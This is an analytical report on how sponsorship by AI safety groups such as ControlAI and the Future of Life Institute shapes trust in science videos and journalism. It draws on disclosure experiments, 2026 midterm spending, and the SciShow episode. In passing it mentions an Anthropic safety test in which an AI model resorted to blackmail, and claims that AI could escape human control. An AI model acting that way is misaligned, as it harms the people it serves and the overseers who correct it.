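*Perceived conflict of interest in health science partnerships* (Besley, McCright and colleagues, 2017) tested how people react to a company's involvement in research. In the first of three online experiments, 526 Americans read about a planned study of whether small amounts of trans fats in food are harmful. Only the list of partners varied. It named one or more of four organizations: the food company Kellogg's, Purdue University, a government health agency and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that campaigns on scientific issues. Every combination appeared, making 15 versions. The second experiment,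 with 627 people, used the same design for a study of genetically modified grains that absorb fewer toxic substances from the soil.

The fairness score is the average of participants' ratings of seven statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four were favourable: the partners would listen to each other's views, draw on the best evidence, keep consumers' interests in mind and work hard to avoid bias. The other three, which were reverse-scored, were that the partners would ignore stakeholders they disagreed with, hide inconvenient findings and slant the research towards industry. Three further statements measured legitimacy, for example whether participants would base decisions about their diet on the results.

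| Partners | Fairness, trans fats | Fairness, modified grains |
|---|---|---|
| Union of Concerned Scientists alone | 5.42 | 5.12 |
| Purdue alone | 5.17 | 5.05 |
| Government agency alone | 4.91 | 4.97 |
| Kellogg's alone | 3.64 | 3.95 |
| Kellogg's and Union of Concerned Scientists | 4.18 | 4.01 |
| All four | 4.56 | 4.80 |
| All except Kellogg's | 5.29 | 5.03 |

Across all the combinations, including Kellogg's lowered fairness by 0.92 points in the first experiment and 0.73 in the second. Including the Union of Concerned Scientists raised it by 0.41 and 0.27. Neither Purdue nor the government agency made a reliable difference. Kellogg's also lowered legitimacy, by about 0.6 and 0.4 points, apparently because people expected an unfair process. (The experiments measured both judgements at the same time, so they can't prove that one caused the other.)

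Adding respectable partners did not fully undo the damage from including Kellogg's. In the trans fats experiment, three other partners together raised the score from 3.64 for Kellogg's alone to 4.56, but the same three scored 5.29 without Kellogg's, a gap of 0.73. The gap for modified grains was only 0.23, but this is weak evidence that the partners made up for Kellogg's there, because each of the two groups had only about 40 people and the margin of error on the gap is roughly 0.6 either way. Besley and colleagues also saw little evidence that particular combinations mattered.

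A real audience would probably react less strongly than the participants did. The researchers excluded people who could not identify the partners, so everyone they counted had noticed the company, whereas many viewers overlook a sponsorship label. The survey wording may also have drawn attention to industry, since one of the seven fairness statements mentions it and the first experiment recruited people for an "Industry Views Survey". On the other hand, students in a pilot study had preferred Kellogg's to similar food companies, so a less popular company might have provoked a stronger reaction.

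In the third experiment, 222 people described the trans fats partnership in their own words. When it included Kellogg's, 77% wrote something negative, compared with 28% when it did not. Most of the critics thought a food company would want a result that suited it. About 30% of those who read about Kellogg's hoped the other partners would keep it in check, and they generally had the most confidence in Purdue. Yet adding Purdue had not reliably raised the fairness score in either earlier experiment, so people may be wrong about what would reassure them.

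The scores for the Union of Concerned Scientists are somewhat encouraging for AI safety organisations. The group campaigns openly, but its involvement made research seem fairer. Participants apparently minded a financial interest much more than strong opinions. However, the group has "scientists" in its name, and the students in the pilot study had rated it above comparable nonprofits, so an organisation with a less reassuring name might not get the same benefit.

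### Names that viewers do not recognise

Few science channel viewers will have heard of ControlAI. The best evidence on unfamiliar sponsors comes from American elections, where groups with bland names pay for attacks on candidates.

In *Attacks without consequence?*, Dowling and Wichowsky (2015) ran three experiments in which people saw the same negative advertisement with different sponsors. Voters usually think less of a candidate who attacks an opponent. Participants were more forgiving of the candidate when a party sponsored the attack, and most forgiving when an independent group did. The most likely explanation is that many people did not connect the group's advertisement with the candidate it helped.

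Viewers of a sponsored video know the creator better than the sponsor. Those who dislike the message will therefore probably blame the creator, and may not notice the organisation that paid for it.

An unfamiliar sponsor can also make the message more convincing. Ridout, Franz and Fowler found in a 2015 experiment that people considered an attack from an unknown group more credible than one from a candidate, and that it changed their voting intentions more. People can see why a candidate would attack her opponent, but an unknown group has no obvious motive and no record they can hold against it. Such groups are common. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *2014 Election Studies Published* (2015), which summarises the paper, 62% of the public had not heard of Crossroads GPS and 76% had not heard of Priorities USA Action, although both groups advertised heavily.

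Naming the donors reduces this advantage. In Dowling and Wichowsky's *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), participants supported the attacked candidate more after seeing who funded the group behind the advertisement. Ridout, Franz and Fowler found that disclosure, whether in the advertisement or through news reports, made the group's attack about as effective as a candidate's own. Groups with many small donors did no better after disclosure than groups with a few large ones, which is discouraging for any organisation that hopes to win trust by collecting small donations.

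The two research teams then worked together to compare disclaimer wordings in *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising* (Dowling, Fowler and colleagues, 2016). They recruited 2,020 people online, who read about an invented state senate race and watched a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent. In one version, a standard line at the end said that "USA Forward", an invented group, had paid for the ad. In another, the line added that the group does not disclose its donors. A third named the largest donors and their gifts, which ranged from $1.1 million to $3 million. The researchers also tested a version from the opposing candidate and one with no sponsor line.

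Erickson lost more than a point on a five-point scale in every version. The standard line made no measurable difference compared with no line. Naming the donors weakened the attack slightly, and more people were willing to vote for Erickson than when the advertisement said the group kept its donors secret. The difference from the version with no line was not statistically significant. The statement about secrecy had almost no effect, perhaps because it was too subtle. The script also attacked "special interests", which may have made everyone think about money regardless of the line.

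A creator who says that ControlAI sponsored her video is being honest, but she gives viewers about as much information as the standard disclosure line. Viewers who do not recognise the name learn little about who wants to persuade them. They would learn more if she named ControlAI's donors, but that would probably make the video a little less persuasive.

Lesenyie studied advertisements about ballot measures, which are closer to AI advocacy because they promote a policy instead of a person. These campaigns often choose names that sound like citizens' movements. The utility Pacific Gas & Electric, for example, created "Californians to Protect Our Right to Vote" and supplied $46.4 million of its $46.5 million. Lesenyie varied the disclosure in six real cases. When people saw the real donor, their support for the measure mostly depended on how credible they found that donor, and donors with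 little credibility provoked a backlash. Showing only the campaign's name could make such a donor's case more persuasive, although in three of the six cases it made no difference compared with no disclosure.

The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, "Protect What's Human", has a similar name. The institute openly announced the campaign as its own, which makes it very different from the utility's. But viewers who remember only the slogan will judge the message by it, and almost everyone favours protecting what is human.

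### AI money in polls and elections

The 2026 midterm elections let American voters react to AI money in particular. Leading the Future, the industry's main network of super PACs, wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws, while Public First Action wants stronger safeguards.

In April, Politico commissioned a poll of 2,035 US adults from Public First, a polling firm whose name is similar to the political group's. *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* reported that 44% said AI was developing too quickly and 43% thought its risks outweighed its benefits. When asked to choose between hypothetical candidates, people were much less likely to choose one whose backers wanted looser AI rules than one whose backers wanted stricter rules for AI and technology companies.

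Poll respondents learned from the questions who was backing each candidate, which real voters seldom know. Only 9% had heard of Leading the Future, compared with 48% for the National Rifle Association, and 29% wrongly thought that oil and gas groups were spending the most. The preference in the poll is therefore a reaction to a description of the sponsor, which an opponent or a journalist would have to supply before it could affect many votes.

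In October, Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported a poll in which voters viewed AI money less favorably than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby group. That ranking doesn't show how many votes a candidate would lose by taking either kind.

Candidates backed by AI groups lost few primaries, but this doesn't show that the money did no harm, because a group can achieve such a record by choosing people who would have won anyway. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) counted 28 candidates with Leading the Future's support by early July, of whom 25 had won, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only one. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows how choosing likely winners worked for Fairshake,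 the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, whose methods the AI groups copied. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Public First Action lost only one contest, a Democratic primary in New York that was also the most expensive. According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First Action spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second despite having almost twice as much money behind him. His loss is only weak evidence that voters don't favour the side that wants stricter rules, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the same law and also campaigned on AI safety.

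Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, instead attributed Bores's rise to a backlash against attacks by Leading the Future. He told Axios for *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and came within a few thousand votes of winning. The backlash may explain the rise, but so could the $15 million of advertising supporting him.

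By autumn the industry had become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The most the industry spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Voters learned from the nickname who was backing Graham, just as respondents to the Politico poll had learned who was backing a candidate.

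White's first count after the November vote, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), shows that the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by then. After the primaries, White was unsure whether voters were punishing technology money or the groups had merely attacked strong candidates, but she thinks the November results made the answer clearer.

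The results are weaker evidence of a backlash than they look. The count combines two industries, and crypto groups spent much more than AI groups. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reported that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats by the end of October. Since Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), many of the candidates these groups backed might have lost without any AI money. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, including those whose backers wanted stricter rules. If the sponsor's identity had mattered as much as it did in the poll, the Republicans backed by Public First Action should have done better than those backed by the industry.

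On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. An industry can evidently be very unpopular without its money doing much visible harm to the people who accept it, at least until somebody points out the connection to voters.

### Donors who invested in Anthropic

Some of the money for AI safety comes from early investors in Anthropic, notably Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn. The company has given $20 million to Public First Action, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given $1 million to the group's network. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) values Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, which would make a 0.1% stake worth almost $1 billion.

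A critic can use these facts to make a serious case that a creator who accepts money from an AI safety organisation is helping to advertise Anthropic, whether she knows it or not. Warnings about AI increase support for regulation, and a rich company with a large safety staff can meet new rules more easily than a small competitor. Anthropic presents itself as the careful AI company, and that reputation becomes more valuable as people become more afraid. Even the claim that AI could soon escape human control makes the product sound extremely powerful.

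Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter limits on political money, makes the broader objection that a few companies can drown out everyone else in a debate about their own regulation. It counts both Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies and investors that have put more than $180 million into super PACs and groups that hide their donors. The objection also applies to companies that ask for stricter rules.

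The best reply is that much of what AI safety organisations want would hurt Anthropic. If governments adopted the laws and treaties that ControlAI wants, every leading AI company would lose its most ambitious project, and Anthropic's shares would presumably fall. Funding that campaign would therefore make little sense for a donor who wanted to protect his investment in Anthropic.

This defence is weaker for Public First Action. CNBC describes its differences with Leading the Future as narrower than the labels "pro" and "anti" regulation suggest. Both accept some safeguards, and they mainly disagree about whether federal law should override state laws. Anthropic could probably operate comfortably under the kind of rules that Public First Action supports, so it is more reasonable to suspect self-interest in this case.

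Defenders can also point out that the Future of Life Institute was founded in 2014 and Anthropic in 2021, so the movement can't have begun as a way of promoting the company. Donors may well have invested because they were already worried about AI. But donors who invested out of conviction still have a reason to favor Anthropic's views, and Cain's work on unconscious bias suggests that they might not notice this bias. Those who have promised their shares to charity gain nothing personally, though their causes will have more to spend if Anthropic prospers.

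Another defence rests on the terms of Anthropic's $20 million gift, which may be used only to educate the public about AI policy and not for election campaigns. This counters the accusation that the company is buying seats in Congress, although the gift may free other donors' money for elections, and Amodei's personal gift went to a network that does spend on them. The restriction does not address worries about public trust, because audiences would want to know that Anthropic had paid for the material educating them.

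Brad Carson, who runs Public First Action, says that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also donated. If so, the group does not simply serve Anthropic. But Public First Action does not publish its donors' names, so outsiders can't verify his claim.

The charge is a poor explanation of why AI safety organisations exist, but it gives audiences a fair reason to ask who funds them. A normal sponsorship label names the organisation that paid the creator, but not the donors behind that organisation, such as the investor in Anthropic or the donors behind "USA Forward".

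Besley and colleagues give a rough idea of what could happen when viewers find out. When Kellogg's joined the Union of Concerned Scientists, the fairness score was 1.24 points lower than for the nonprofit alone in the trans fats experiment and 1.11 points lower in the other. The drop would probably be smaller for an AI safety organisation, because a donor's shares are a looser connection than a company's direct participation. It should be smallest for organisations that publicly demand laws Anthropic would dislike, since their viewers can see that the company is not dictating the message.

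## Payment and control over what is said

Viewers learn from a sponsorship label that the sponsor paid, but not whether it also chose the subject, corrected the draft or wrote the script. Those details may matter more than the money. A reporter funded by a grant from an AI safety donor can still write that the donor's fears are exaggerated, unlike a presenter who has agreed to read the donor's script.

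Editorial control is the power to decide or approve what goes into a piece of content. It often comes with payment, but a donor can also cover a channel's costs for a year without reviewing any of its videos. Influence is also possible without payment, as when CeSIA checked a French YouTuber's arguments for free.

### A scale of editorial control

| Arrangement | What the sponsor decides | What the creator decides | Closest AI case |
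|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted grant | Whom to pay | Everything else | Tarbell Center grants, though the centre also picks the stories |
| Topic quota | How much of the output covers the subject | What to claim about it | Frame Fellowship |
| Sponsor's fact-check | Which statements to challenge | Whether to accept the corrections | CeSIA's advice to French creators |
| Joint script | The wording, with the creator | The wording, with the sponsor | Rational Animations and ControlAI |
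| Supplied script | Almost everything | Whether to take the job | The offer Sabine Hossenfelder refused |

The best-known case, SciShow's episode for ControlAI, is missing from the table because neither side's public statements explain who controlled the script.

A sponsor's fact-check is hard to judge because its effect depends largely on whether the creator may ignore it. If she may, she gets a free expert reader, which could help a general science channel covering AI. If her fee depends on the sponsor's approval, the sponsor has a veto, whatever the contract calls it. Even an honest checker will probably catch some kinds of error more reliably than others. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone will quickly notice a sentence that understates the danger but may miss one that overstates it. The script would then have fewer errors, but most of the remaining ones would favour the sponsor's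 view.

The scale also leaves out unspoken pressure. The advisers in Cain's coin-jar experiments inflated their figures without being told to, and a creator who hopes for another grant next year may also slant their work in the funder's favor without instruction.

### Journalists with grants

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism comes closest to giving money without controlling what is said. It gives grants of up to $20,000 for individual stories and pays the salaries of fellows who spend up to two years in newsrooms such as Bloomberg, NBC News and The Guardian.

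Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile article in a partisan newsletter, describes the centre's independence rules while attacking them. Under these rules, donors have no involvement in the journalism. A panel of judges scores the applications, and staff make the final choice when the judges disagree. Staff do not see or shape a story before publication, and each funded article ends with a line crediting the grant. Dossier has no reason to flatter the centre, so these probably are its rules. Dossier offers no evidence on how well the staff follow them, though it concedes that nobody has found a memo giving reporters orders.

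Dossier mainly objects that the centre can influence what is written without giving orders, because choosing which pitches to fund with thousands of dollars is already a use of editorial power. It says the selection criteria steer applicants towards companies' safety pledges, dangerous capabilities and corporate misconduct.

This is a good argument, and the independence rules do not answer it. Suppose a newsroom can afford ten AI stories a year, on a mixture of subjects, and grants pay for five more about dangerous capabilities. Even if every story is accurate and no donor has interfered with any of them, readers would come away with a different picture of AI, and they could not learn why from the credit line under each article.

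But Dossier claims much more than this. It calls the centre an influence operation, and to support that it would need to compare the pitches that won money with those that lost, or show that funded reporters cover AI differently from their unfunded colleagues. It does neither. It also suggests that the funding serves Anthropic, in which the centre's main donor has a large stake, yet a reporter who investigates whether AI companies keep their safety pledges will presumably investigate Anthropic's as well. And although Dossier insists that readers have no way of knowing who paid for a story, its own article opens with the credit line that tells them. (The line names the centre and not the donor behind it, so the complaint is half right.)

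Newsroom editing is another safeguard, which Dossier hardly discusses. A funded journalist, unlike most YouTube creators, still has to get a story past an editor who can reject it and whose own reputation suffers if it is wrong.

### Quotas

For eight weeks, the Frame Fellowship required 60% of fellows' output to concern AI's effects on society, but it did not require them to take a particular view. As written, the rule would have let a fellow meet it with optimistic videos about AI tutors.

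Some evidence suggests that fellows used this freedom. Janet Oganah, who posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mostly covers AI in relation to work and jobs. She told The Philadelphia Inquirer that about 70% of her audience are women, many of them in the African diaspora, and that they might otherwise hear nothing from the Bay Area's AI community. She also said that people elsewhere may be starting to feel AI's effects "in a completely different way". A funder worried about extinction is unlikely to have written that remark for her.

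The programme had gentler ways to influence its fellows. At the closing event, Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, described how he tells strangers in bars and airports that we might all die. Drew Spartz, whose channel Species covers AI safety, said a video about an Anthropic experiment flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, after which it reached 10 million views. The fellows were free to ignore these examples, though most were new to the subject.

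A quota is also awkward to disclose. A fellow who publishes 20 videos in the eight weeks might normally have made two of them about AI. The rule requires twelve, so ten are about AI because of the fellowship, but no one, including her, can say which ten. A label on all twelve would cover two that she would have made anyway. It would also miss the main effect, which is that her followers suddenly see many more videos about AI and may conclude that she has become worried about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer doesn't report what the fellows told their followers.

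A second Berkeley programme, a residency called Plz Don't Kill Us, appears to have a much stricter rule. *Grimes, AI Doom, and a Berkeley Residency*, a blog post by the company Winsome Marketing, reports that up to 100 creators receive free housing and food in exchange for making daily short videos about existential risk from AI. The residency's mentors include the musician Grimes and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. One blog post is thin evidence for these terms, but if they are accurate, the assigned subject comes close to requiring residents to conclude that the danger is serious. A resident who came to think the danger was small could in theory say so in the daily videos, but would need some courage to do it.

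### A script written together

Rational Animations, an animated explainer channel, produced a video with ControlAI about what happens if AI keeps improving. Arthur Frost, one of the channel's writers, wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder. They adapted it from *The Compendium*, an online document Miotti helped write, which argues that AI could cause human extinction. ControlAI also gave extensive feedback over several rounds. Few sponsors have been this involved in a script and this open about it.

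However, this openness was in the channel's written announcement, and viewers who only watched the video were told less. Near the end, the narrator thanks "our friends at ControlAI" and tells viewers "it's because of their support that you can watch it now". A few seconds later he sends them to ControlAI's website to join the movement. An attentive viewer would understand that ControlAI had paid for the video and wanted something from her, but she would have no reason to suspect that its founder had helped write the script, including its praise for warnings like his own.

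The acknowledgement also comes at the end. Eisend and colleagues linked that position to the largest loss of credibility, although their evidence on timing was weak.

The narrator adds that the subject has always been important to the channel, and its earlier videos support him. The scale doesn't capture how much a sponsorship changes what a channel would otherwise have said. ControlAI had a great deal of control over the script, but Rational Animations already agreed with it and would probably have made a similar video alone. Sponsorship can change the content far more on a channel where the sponsor has less control, if that channel would otherwise have ignored the subject or reached a different conclusion.

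The script is fairly careful in places. It answers two common doubts, that AI systems don't really think and that progress will hit a wall, and says that nobody knows when superintelligence might arrive. But it also claims that the founders of every top AI company have spoken out about the risk of extinction. That is true only if Meta isn't a top AI company, because Mark Zuckerberg has long dismissed doomsday warnings. The exaggeration remained after several rounds of feedback from a specialist organisation whose case it helped.

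### The offer Hossenfelder refused

Sabine Hossenfelder is a German theoretical physicist with a large YouTube following. She turned down an offer of money to tell her viewers that AI will kill us, and published a video about the offer on 5 September 2026. According to Huxiu, the script was already written and left her little room for changes, specifying which papers she should cite, which warnings she should repeat and how frightened she should look.

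Second-hand accounts of the video disagree about whether she named the people behind the offer. In Huxiu's version, a lobbying firm approached her and would not reveal its client. If that is right, the client could equally have been an AI safety organisation or a company hoping for rules that hurt its rivals. Huxiu names neither the firm nor the client, so neither can be asked to confirm or deny the story.

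Hossenfelder had little obvious reason to invent the offer, and she also reported that people pay for the opposite message. Her claim that most such deals go undisclosed is harder to accept, since she doesn't know about everyone else's offers. Somebody was probably willing to pay for a scripted warning about AI, but this case cannot show how many creators accepted, because viewers mostly hear about these offers from people who refused them.

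Huxiu cites *Wired* reporting that Build American AI, a group on the other side of the debate that opposes strict regulation, offered TikTok creators $5,000 a video to follow a script about how safety rules would make America lose the technology race.

The Future of Life Institute's campaign "Protect What's Human" may also come close to this end of the scale. According to Huxiu, creators draft a video from a common framework, revise it, publish it, and are paid 10 to 15 working days later. The recruitment page repeatedly mentions hard work, family, faith and freedom. If creators must revise until the agency is satisfied, the agency has a veto even though it doesn't write the lines. However, Huxiu is the only source for these terms.

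A creator who reads a supplied script uses her own judgement only in deciding whether to accept it. Her followers trust her because she has been right, or at least thoughtful, about other things, but that judgement did not shape the words she is reading.

### SciShow and ControlAI

On 31 October 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced on Bluesky "a new video we partnered with SciShow on". Hank Green, who has been making educational videos for nearly 20 years, presents the episode, *We've Lost Control of AI*. SciShow has more than 8 million subscribers. According to the description of another SciShow episode, *AI Doesn't Need To Be Self-Aware To Be Dangerous*, the channel produced it "in partnership with the Future of Life Institute". The description also links to the institute's article on why people could not simply switch off a dangerous AI.

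The critics all knew who had sponsored "We've Lost Control of AI", but it is less clear what viewers could learn about the terms, partly because everyone involved uses soft words. ControlAI "partnered" with SciShow, and in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (2026) Miotti describes such videos as made "in collaboration" with creators, whereas The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the episode a paid post. Other videos are even less clear. The description of *Three Specific Ways AI Could Kill Us All*, from the science channel MinuteEarth, opens with an appeal to "take action to prevent the AI apocalypse" and a link to ControlAI's campaign. A reader can tell from that line what ControlAI wants her to do, but not whether it paid.

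The software developer Carl Brown, who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, responded with *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*. He disputes the episode's comparison of AI with the Manhattan Project, its use of OpenAI's result at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its example from Anthropic's safety tests. He also argues that the episode plays down practical harms that people can already see. ControlAI once approached Brown about a collaboration, and after looking into the organisation he concluded that it was acting as a propaganda arm of the AI industry.

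fromjason.xyz's *Hank Green And The Fantastical Tales of God AIs* (2025) takes up Brown's case and adds a close reading of the episode. In it Green cites the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence from May 2023 that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. News outlets treated it at the time as a warning from leading figures in the field, as Michigan Public did in *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed* (2023). Green tells viewers that Nobel Prize winners signed it. The essay denies this and says that the laureates signed a different document, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which lists dangers such as disinformation and mass unemployment and never mentions extinction.

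Green was right about this, since Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis both signed the Statement on AI Risk. The mistake is understandable, because they signed in 2023 and won their Nobel Prizes in 2024, Hinton for physics and Hassabis for chemistry, so reports from 2023 don't describe them as laureates. The Rational Animations narrator makes a small error in the other direction by saying that Nobel Prize winners signed in 2023.

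Brown's larger accusation is that ControlAI is a mouthpiece for the industry. This is hard to reconcile with its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, where ControlAI demands a ban on developing superintelligence.

The essay is more useful on what Green leaves out. Its author watched the episode three times and noticed that Green reads the statement almost word for word but omits "extinction". The video's description also omits the word, but the ControlAI page it sends viewers to uses it three times. The essay suggests that the omission was a tactic to worry viewers just enough that they click, but acknowledges that Green may simply have been embarrassed.

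The episode's omission of the word "extinction" is some evidence that ControlAI did not dictate the script. Extinction is central to ControlAI's case, and Miotti prides himself on telling lawmakers about it "without mincing words", so a script dictated by ControlAI would probably have included the word. SciShow may have insisted on something milder.

Other wording suggests the sponsor's influence. Green introduces the signatories as "Nobel Prize winners, scientists, and even AI company CEOs". The Rational Animations script, which Miotti co-wrote, uses the same order and the same "even", as does the list of people who have warned of extinction at the start of his impact report. SciShow's writers may have worked from a briefing, or they may have read ControlAI's website. The two clues together suggest that the sponsor's material reached the script and that SciShow kept the power to change it.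 That would put the episode close to a sponsor's fact-check or a loose joint script, but this is a guess from a few phrases.

In his statement to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Green said he wanted to help viewers understand AI better through a variety of views. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, Senator Bernie Sanders and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The interviews are fair evidence that nobody had bought his opinion, but he didn't explain who chose the episode's sources or whether ControlAI approved the script.

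He also said that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", while taking the other side seriously. ControlAI's position is very different. SciShow is scripted and has several presenters, so regular viewers may not take every line as the presenter's own belief. But many people trust Green in particular, and his doubts would have been among the most informative things he could tell them about the sponsor's message.

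### When the sponsor's cause is the subject

Creators often take sponsors, and viewers are used to it. For example, a channel might interrupt an episode about volcanoes for a minute to recommend a language app. The app's makers want people to see the advertisement. Their money pays for the episode's research, but they have no stake in whether it is accurate.

fromjason.xyz describes the difference well. A technology reviewer who talks about iPads and then promotes a screen protector has made a video of his own and put an advertisement into it, whereas with the SciShow episode "the video itself is the advertisement". YouTube draws a similar line in its help pages. YouTube describes a sponsorship as something that generally promotes a third party's message without building it into the content. ControlAI's message is the content, which makes the episode more like a paid product placement that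 lasts from beginning to end.

YouTube's standard notice doesn't help viewers tell these apart. When a creator marks a video as containing paid promotion, a message disclosing this appears for the first ten seconds, according to YouTube's *Add paid product placements, sponsorships & endorsements*. The message is the same for a minute about a language app and for an entire episode about the sponsor's cause.

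The missing boundary between advertisement and content makes it harder for viewers to guard against persuasion. Viewers know to apply their persuasion knowledge when an advertisement begins and that they can relax when it ends, but in "We've Lost Control of AI" they have to decide sentence by sentence whether to apply it. Some will discount the whole episode, including its well-documented experiments, while others will accept the sponsor's selection of facts as SciShow's.

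Selection is the larger problem because viewers can't check it by watching. A viewer can look up whether an AI system behaved as the presenter describes, but she can't see that a writer cut a paragraph on job losses, or know whether he cut it for length or because the sponsor cares about something else. Brown's complaint about practical harms concerns selection, and it would be a reasonable criticism of an unsponsored episode too. Sponsorship makes the criticism more damaging because viewers can no longer assume the omission was an innocent editorial choice.

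An app maker that sponsors a video gets a minute of a charming presenter's time. ControlAI also gets the methods that made SciShow credible, such as its research and calm explanations, applied to its own case. At the call to action, the science programme becomes a campaign for a particular law. SciShow's record is a good reason to believe what it says about how AI systems behave, but a much weaker reason to write to a lawmaker.

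The arrangement has some merits. SciShow's staff presumably investigated AI before they made an episode about it, whereas Green has probably not investigated the claims he reads when he advertises an app. The sponsor's aim is also easy to guess from its name, ControlAI. And if viewers react to videos as Besley and colleagues' participants reacted to research partnerships, many will forgive a nonprofit sponsor that seems to believe the message it pays for.

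A lot depends on whether the creator could have disagreed. If SciShow was free to conclude that the danger was remote and still keep the fee, ControlAI paid for an episode about its subject and risked an unfavorable conclusion. Otherwise, it paid for the conclusion too. Viewers cannot tell which happened, and would judge the episode differently if they could.

### What the objections show about trust

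Brown's video and the essay show that the episode annoyed some people a great deal, but not how SciShow's audience as a whole reacted. If 5,000 different people had written angry comments, that would be less than 0.3% of the episode's 1.8 million views. The other viewers may have found it convincing, soon forgotten it, or quietly decided to trust the channel less. People who make response videos are also unusual viewers. Brown, for example, had already investigated ControlAI and disliked it.

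The objectors also disagreed with each other. When someone shared Brown's video on a discussion site, some commenters thought SciShow's script was poor, others thought Brown's accusation of lying rested mainly on his own opinion of how fast AI is progressing, and one disliked both videos.

It is unclear how much of the anger, if any, was about money. The essay on fromjason.xyz is at least as harsh about Green's hour-long interview with Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as about the sponsored episode, and Green lists that interview among his unsponsored work. The essayist would evidently have objected to an unsponsored episode with the same message. The sponsorship seems mainly to have confirmed a suspicion he already had about the content.

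SciShow also draws this kind of criticism without an AI sponsor. Daily Dot reported that its episode "Physicists Don't Understand Why Knitting Works" drew many comments and response videos from knitters, who felt it dismissed the skill and history of their craft. Green answered them on TikTok after days of reading. A channel with 8 million subscribers will fairly often offend someone, so a handful of response videos is not a sign that sponsorship did unusual harm.

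Better evidence would come from asking the same viewers how much they trusted SciShow before and after the episode, or from checking whether people who watched it came back less often than people who missed it. This would be difficult to start now. Rogelberg (2026) reported that in August 2026 fans accused Green of using AI to help produce his videos, and that he apologised and said he would make fewer of them. If a survey today found lower trust in him, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was that controversy or the episode ControlAI paid for.

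## Hidden sponsorship and what happens when it is exposed

SciShow's critics could argue about ControlAI's influence on the episode because they knew ControlAI had paid for it. When a sponsor hides the payment, viewers do not know to question its influence. The sponsor avoids the loss of credibility that a label usually brings but risks a third party exposing the payment.

### How sponsors stay out of sight

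The simplest way to hide sponsorship is to say nothing about it. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) describes Josh Greene, an American influencer with nearly 800,000 followers. In the 2026 election cycle he received money from at least seven politicians or groups supporting them, and he did not always tell his viewers. Greene says he accepts money only from candidates he would support anyway. He may well be sincere, but followers who did not know about the money could not judge that.

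Viewers who see a vague label, such as "ad" with no sponsor's name, learn that somebody paid but not who. They have to guess the motive and can easily guess wrong. Someone who sees "ad" on a video praising American AI will probably assume that a company is selling a chatbot, when the sponsor may want to change the law.

A front group speaks under its own name for a funder whose role it conceals, so even a label that names the group can mislead. Pfau, Haigh and colleagues (2007), in *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns*, distinguish this from ordinary third-party endorsement. An honest sponsor seeks support from an existing group that people know, whereas a front group's sponsors usually create it to hide their identity. ControlAI is not a front group by that standard, however few donors it has, because it campaigns openly for its own aims. Public First Action is harder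 to classify because its purpose is plain but it does not publish its donors' names.

A chain of contractors can also hide a sponsor without anyone lying. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California hired a digital strategy firm, which hired a second company, which paid Greene through his agency. New York Times reporters could trace the money only because California requires campaigns to report payments to subcontractors. Federal campaigns do not have to report them.

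### What front groups gain and lose

Pfau and colleagues ran their four-week experiment on 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest. They used three real front groups. The National Wetlands Coalition opposed limits on developing wetlands, Citizens for Better Medicare opposed government control of drug prices, and Keep America Beautiful opposed regulation to reduce litter. Each student began with a favourable view of government action on their assigned issue.

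In the first week the students rated the issue, the front group and one of its corporate sponsors (Exxon-Mobil, Merck or Pepsi-Cola). In the third week they read a press release from the front group that did not mention the company. In the fourth week they read a news story that exposed the group's real aims and named the company behind it. They repeated the ratings after each text, on scales from 1 to 7.

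| Average rating | At the start | After the press release | After exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for government action | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Front group's credibility | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Front group's reputation | 4.57 | 4.87 | 3.94 |
| Company's credibility | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |
| Company's reputation | 5.08 | 5.23 | 4.55 |

The press release lowered support for government action by about a quarter of a point and made the front group more credible. Exposing the sponsorship then cut the group's credibility by almost a full point, to well below where it had started. The companies had not reliably gained from the campaign, since nobody knew they were involved, but they ended up about half a point worse off.

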